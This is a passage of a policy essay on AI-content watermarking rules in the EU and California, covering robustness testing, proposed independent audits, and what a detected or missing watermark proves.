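The contest provides evidence for that stronger claim. Its organisers reported that the top teams removed at least 89% of the watermarks on average. That result applies to particular watermarks under particular rules, so using it to justify a rule for lawmakers requires an inference. Nemecek and colleagues do not cite the contest, although they propose its forerunner, *WAVES*, as the official test for images.

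### What the rules require

The EU's marking duty now covers both old and new systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave generators on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains that companies must both mark content and give people a way to detect the mark. A company may use one technique or several, provided the whole system meets the four requirements of Article 50(2). How demanding this is depends on the phrase "technically feasible". According to the law firm Covington, the Commission's draft guidelines of May tied the phrase to currently available technology and methods. On that reading, a company would not break the law merely because its mark failed against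 an attack that no available mark could resist.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, was published on 10 June and sets out in more detail how companies can meet the duty. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, signing is voluntary and the Code will be reviewed at least every two years. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, judged the Code adequate in July. But signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies.

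The Code marks mandatory measures with "will" and optional ones with "encouraged" or "may". The main provisions on images for a company that signs are as follows.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Two layers of marking: signed metadata and an invisible watermark | Mandatory, except in some closed physical products |
| Tests before release and regularly afterwards | Mandatory |
| Assessment of resistance to deliberate attack | Mandatory, but the company chooses the attacks |
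| A minimum detection rate after an attack | None set |
| Independent experts and red teaming | Optional |
| Work on public benchmarks | Optional |
| Free detector access for independent researchers, with no limit on volume | Mandatory |

The two-layer rule applies only while no single technique meets all four legal requirements. A company could switch to one technique if it proved on recognised benchmarks that the technique worked at least as well as the two layers.

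The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues sets different robustness requirements for everyday changes and attacks. Signatories must ensure that their systems withstand typical processing, including compression, cropping, rotation, screenshots, and printing and scanning. For attacks such as removal and regeneration, they must assess resilience against threats they consider plausible. The Code also requires systems to keep working under attack "to the extent technically feasible", but it sets no numerical threshold, so a regulator would find it hard to show that a company had failed.

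The Code's measure of resistance to attack is also poorly suited to removal. It is based on whether the system can verify that a mark is intact or detect that someone has tampered with it, which works for forgery or a partly damaged mark. After a complete removal, there is no mark left to verify, and the detector cannot distinguish the image from one that never had a mark. A detection rate after attack, like the contest's, would measure this failure directly.

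Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test against their own internal benchmarks and industry practice, subject to review by the authorities. The EU Code therefore requires adversarial assessment but not independent adversarial testing. Its rule on detector access could matter more than the optional red teaming. Signatories would have to let independent researchers run as many queries as they need, whereas Google's public detector bars bulk queries.

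California's standard is no more precise than the EU's. SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but AB 853 delayed it to 2 August 2026 to match the EU's date. During hearings on AB 853, industry representatives argued that compression and similar processing can destroy provenance data even when nobody intends to remove it. Tests by Nemecek and colleagues support this claim for text and audio, but much less for images. The researchers describe both jurisdictions as waiting for the same benchmark, which does not yet exist.

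### A proposal for independent testing

To fill the gap, Nemecek and colleagues propose technical requirements, independent audits and legal enforcement, each feeding into the others.

The technical requirements would come from a shared library of tests for each medium. A system would pass for ordinary high-stakes use if its detector found at least 90% of marks after the listed edits, with a false positive rate of at most 1%. For critical uses, the thresholds would be 95% and 0.1%. Every provider would submit its system to the library and publish the results.

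Nemecek and colleagues applied the lower bar to 500 marked outputs from each system. PixelSeal, Meta's image watermark, passed with 100% detection after both compression and noise. Detection of SynthID's text watermark fell to 6.4% after paraphrasing. When they summarised unmarked text, the detector wrongly flagged 27.5% of the summaries, although they had set its threshold to flag about 1% of unedited text. A test that checks false positives only before editing would have missed this.

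Accredited laboratories would carry out the audits before release, periodically afterwards, and after any serious failure. Auditors would query the detector on the company's premises without seeing its secret keys. Regulators would then require certification for sensitive uses, keep a public register of results, and penalise companies that made misleading claims or refused an audit.

The model for this is the testing of cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts an international standard, private laboratories test products against it, and NIST validates the results. Companies show the laboratories their designs under a confidentiality agreement, and only the outcome becomes public. NIST has no power to regulate companies, but government purchasing rules require its certificates.

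This precedent shows that outsiders can test a secret product without exposing it. It is weaker evidence that a watermark certificate would mean much. Laboratories check cryptographic modules against methods that specialists already trust, but no invisible watermark has earned comparable trust. A laboratory could confirm that a company had installed its watermark correctly without learning much about whether a new attack would remove it.

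Nemecek and colleagues warn against relying on one fixed test, citing Volkswagen, whose diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years until outside researchers measured emissions on the road. A watermark developer can produce a similar result without cheating, just by tuning a watermark to a published list of attacks, as entrants to the JPEG Trust challenge could.

The proposed passing thresholds have the same weakness, because they refer to a named version of a fixed test. The threshold for critical uses requires 95% of watermarks to survive at a false positive rate of 0.1%. In the contest, which used the same rate, no more than about 11% survived the top teams' attacks on average. Some of those watermarks might still have passed a test of routine edits. For any use where someone has a motive to remove the watermark, the relevant certificate is the higher one, which involves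 real attackers.

### Objections and replies

Such a test is useful even if every watermark will eventually fail it, because it can measure how much effort removal takes. Nemecek and colleagues accept a mathematical proof that an attacker without limits can remove any watermark, and they exclude such attackers from their tests. A test therefore has to state the limits on the attacker's resources. The contest came close to doing this by limiting the time and the number of scored submissions. The effort needed can fall quickly, as the speed of the later RAVEN attack shows, so a certificate based on past attacks should expire.

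Testing can also help attackers. Watermarks are unusually exposed because companies cannot replace the marks in images already in circulation. Confidential laboratory tests reduce the risk but require the public to trust the laboratory. A reasonable compromise is to publish the watermark's survival rate and the attacker's budget but withhold the working attack method. Secrecy offers only limited protection, though, since the contest's black-box teams did well without knowing how the images had been marked.

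The burden on small developers is a more practical problem. Under the proposal by Nemecek and colleagues, submitting a system to the shared library would require little more than uploading it. The full audit would be paid for by the business that uses a model in a sensitive setting, not by the developer who released it for free. The EU code likewise lets smaller companies rely on their suppliers' tests. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may also charge for very heavy use of a costly detector, unless the user is a researcher or regulator.

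These measures address cost but not coverage. Anyone who can modify an open model may be able to turn off its watermark, and auditing the original release doesn't prevent that. A single pass through a model that adds no watermark can also make an existing one much harder to detect. In an experiment on text by Nemecek and colleagues, the detector found SynthID's mark in 82% of the original passages but in only about 7% after such a model had paraphrased them. Exempting small developers from marking altogether would leave many such models available.

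Defenders of the current rules can point out that the watermark is only one layer. NIST recommends combining watermarks with signed metadata and with classifiers that look for traces of AI generation, because one can work where another fails. Under the EU code, all the marking techniques are also judged together rather than one by one.

How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail separately. If ordinary handling destroyed the metadata in half of all images and the watermark in a tenth, and the two losses were unrelated, only one image in twenty would lose both. A deliberate attack breaks that assumption. Someone who redraws an image with another model and saves the result as a new file removes the signed metadata and damages the watermark at the same time. Against this attacker, the two layers give little more protection than the watermark alone. The company can also keep a fingerprint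 of each image, a compact description that it can search for later, though this is optional under the Code. An attacker cannot delete the company's records, but a redrawn image may no longer match them.

Nemecek and colleagues think standards bodies could assemble the benchmarks within a year, but they expect enforcement and international recognition to take two to four years. Most images that companies release without marks in the meantime will stay unmarked. Deployment also produces evidence that laboratories cannot, such as the SynthID mark that survived screenshots in the fake picture of Mitch McConnell. These are good reasons not to make companies pass an adversarial test before they mark images, but much weaker reasons to treat an untested mark as proof.

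### Using a mark and treating it as proof

A watermark that stops only casual removal can still be useful, because most people who share an image have no reason to attack the watermark. How useful it is depends on whether the detector finds a mark.

Suppose that AI made half of a set of disputed images and that every AI-made image began with a watermark. Let *s* be the share of those marks that survive and *f* the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule,

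P(AI | mark found) = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

P(AI | no mark found) = (1 − *s*) / ((1 − *s*) + (1 − *f*))

The results below use an *f* of 0.1%, as in the contest, except in the last row. That row shows the results if forgers have also added watermarks to some genuine pictures, raising *f* to 5%.

| Situation | Chance AI made it, if a mark is found | Chance AI made it, if none is found |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of marks survive | 99.9% | 1% |
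| 10% of marks survive | 99% | 47% |
| 10% survive, and forgers are active | 67% | 49% |

Even if attackers have removed the watermarks from nine in ten watermarked images, an image that still has a watermark is almost certainly AI-made, unless forged watermarks are common. But a missing watermark is then almost no evidence that an image isn't AI-made. If the chance that AI made the image was 50% before the test, finding no watermark lowers it only to 47%.

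False positives matter more when a platform checks every image rather than only disputed ones. If one image in a thousand were AI-generated and watermarked, a detector that caught every watermark but had a false positive rate of 0.1% would be wrong about half the time when it reported one.

Relying on a detected mark requires different tests from relying on a missing one. Before a platform or court treats a detected mark as proof that AI made an image, testers should measure false positives on genuine photographs and try to forge the mark. Before anyone treats a missing mark as evidence that a photograph is genuine, testers should try to remove the mark, as contestants did in the competition. Article 50(2) obliges companies to mark their output but does not settle what a court or platform should conclude when it finds a mark or fails to find one. Lawmakers can therefore keep the marking duty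 and still require tests before they attach further consequences to a mark.

Marking only some AI-generated images could mislead the public even if no law treats watermarks as proof. Nemecek and colleagues cite psychological research in which warnings on some false headlines made people more likely to believe the false ones without warnings. They blame false confidence on unaudited watermarks and expect audits and disclosure of known failures to prevent it. Their answer seems incomplete because the headline effect came from labelling only some of the false content, and audits would not add marks to images from generators that never apply them.
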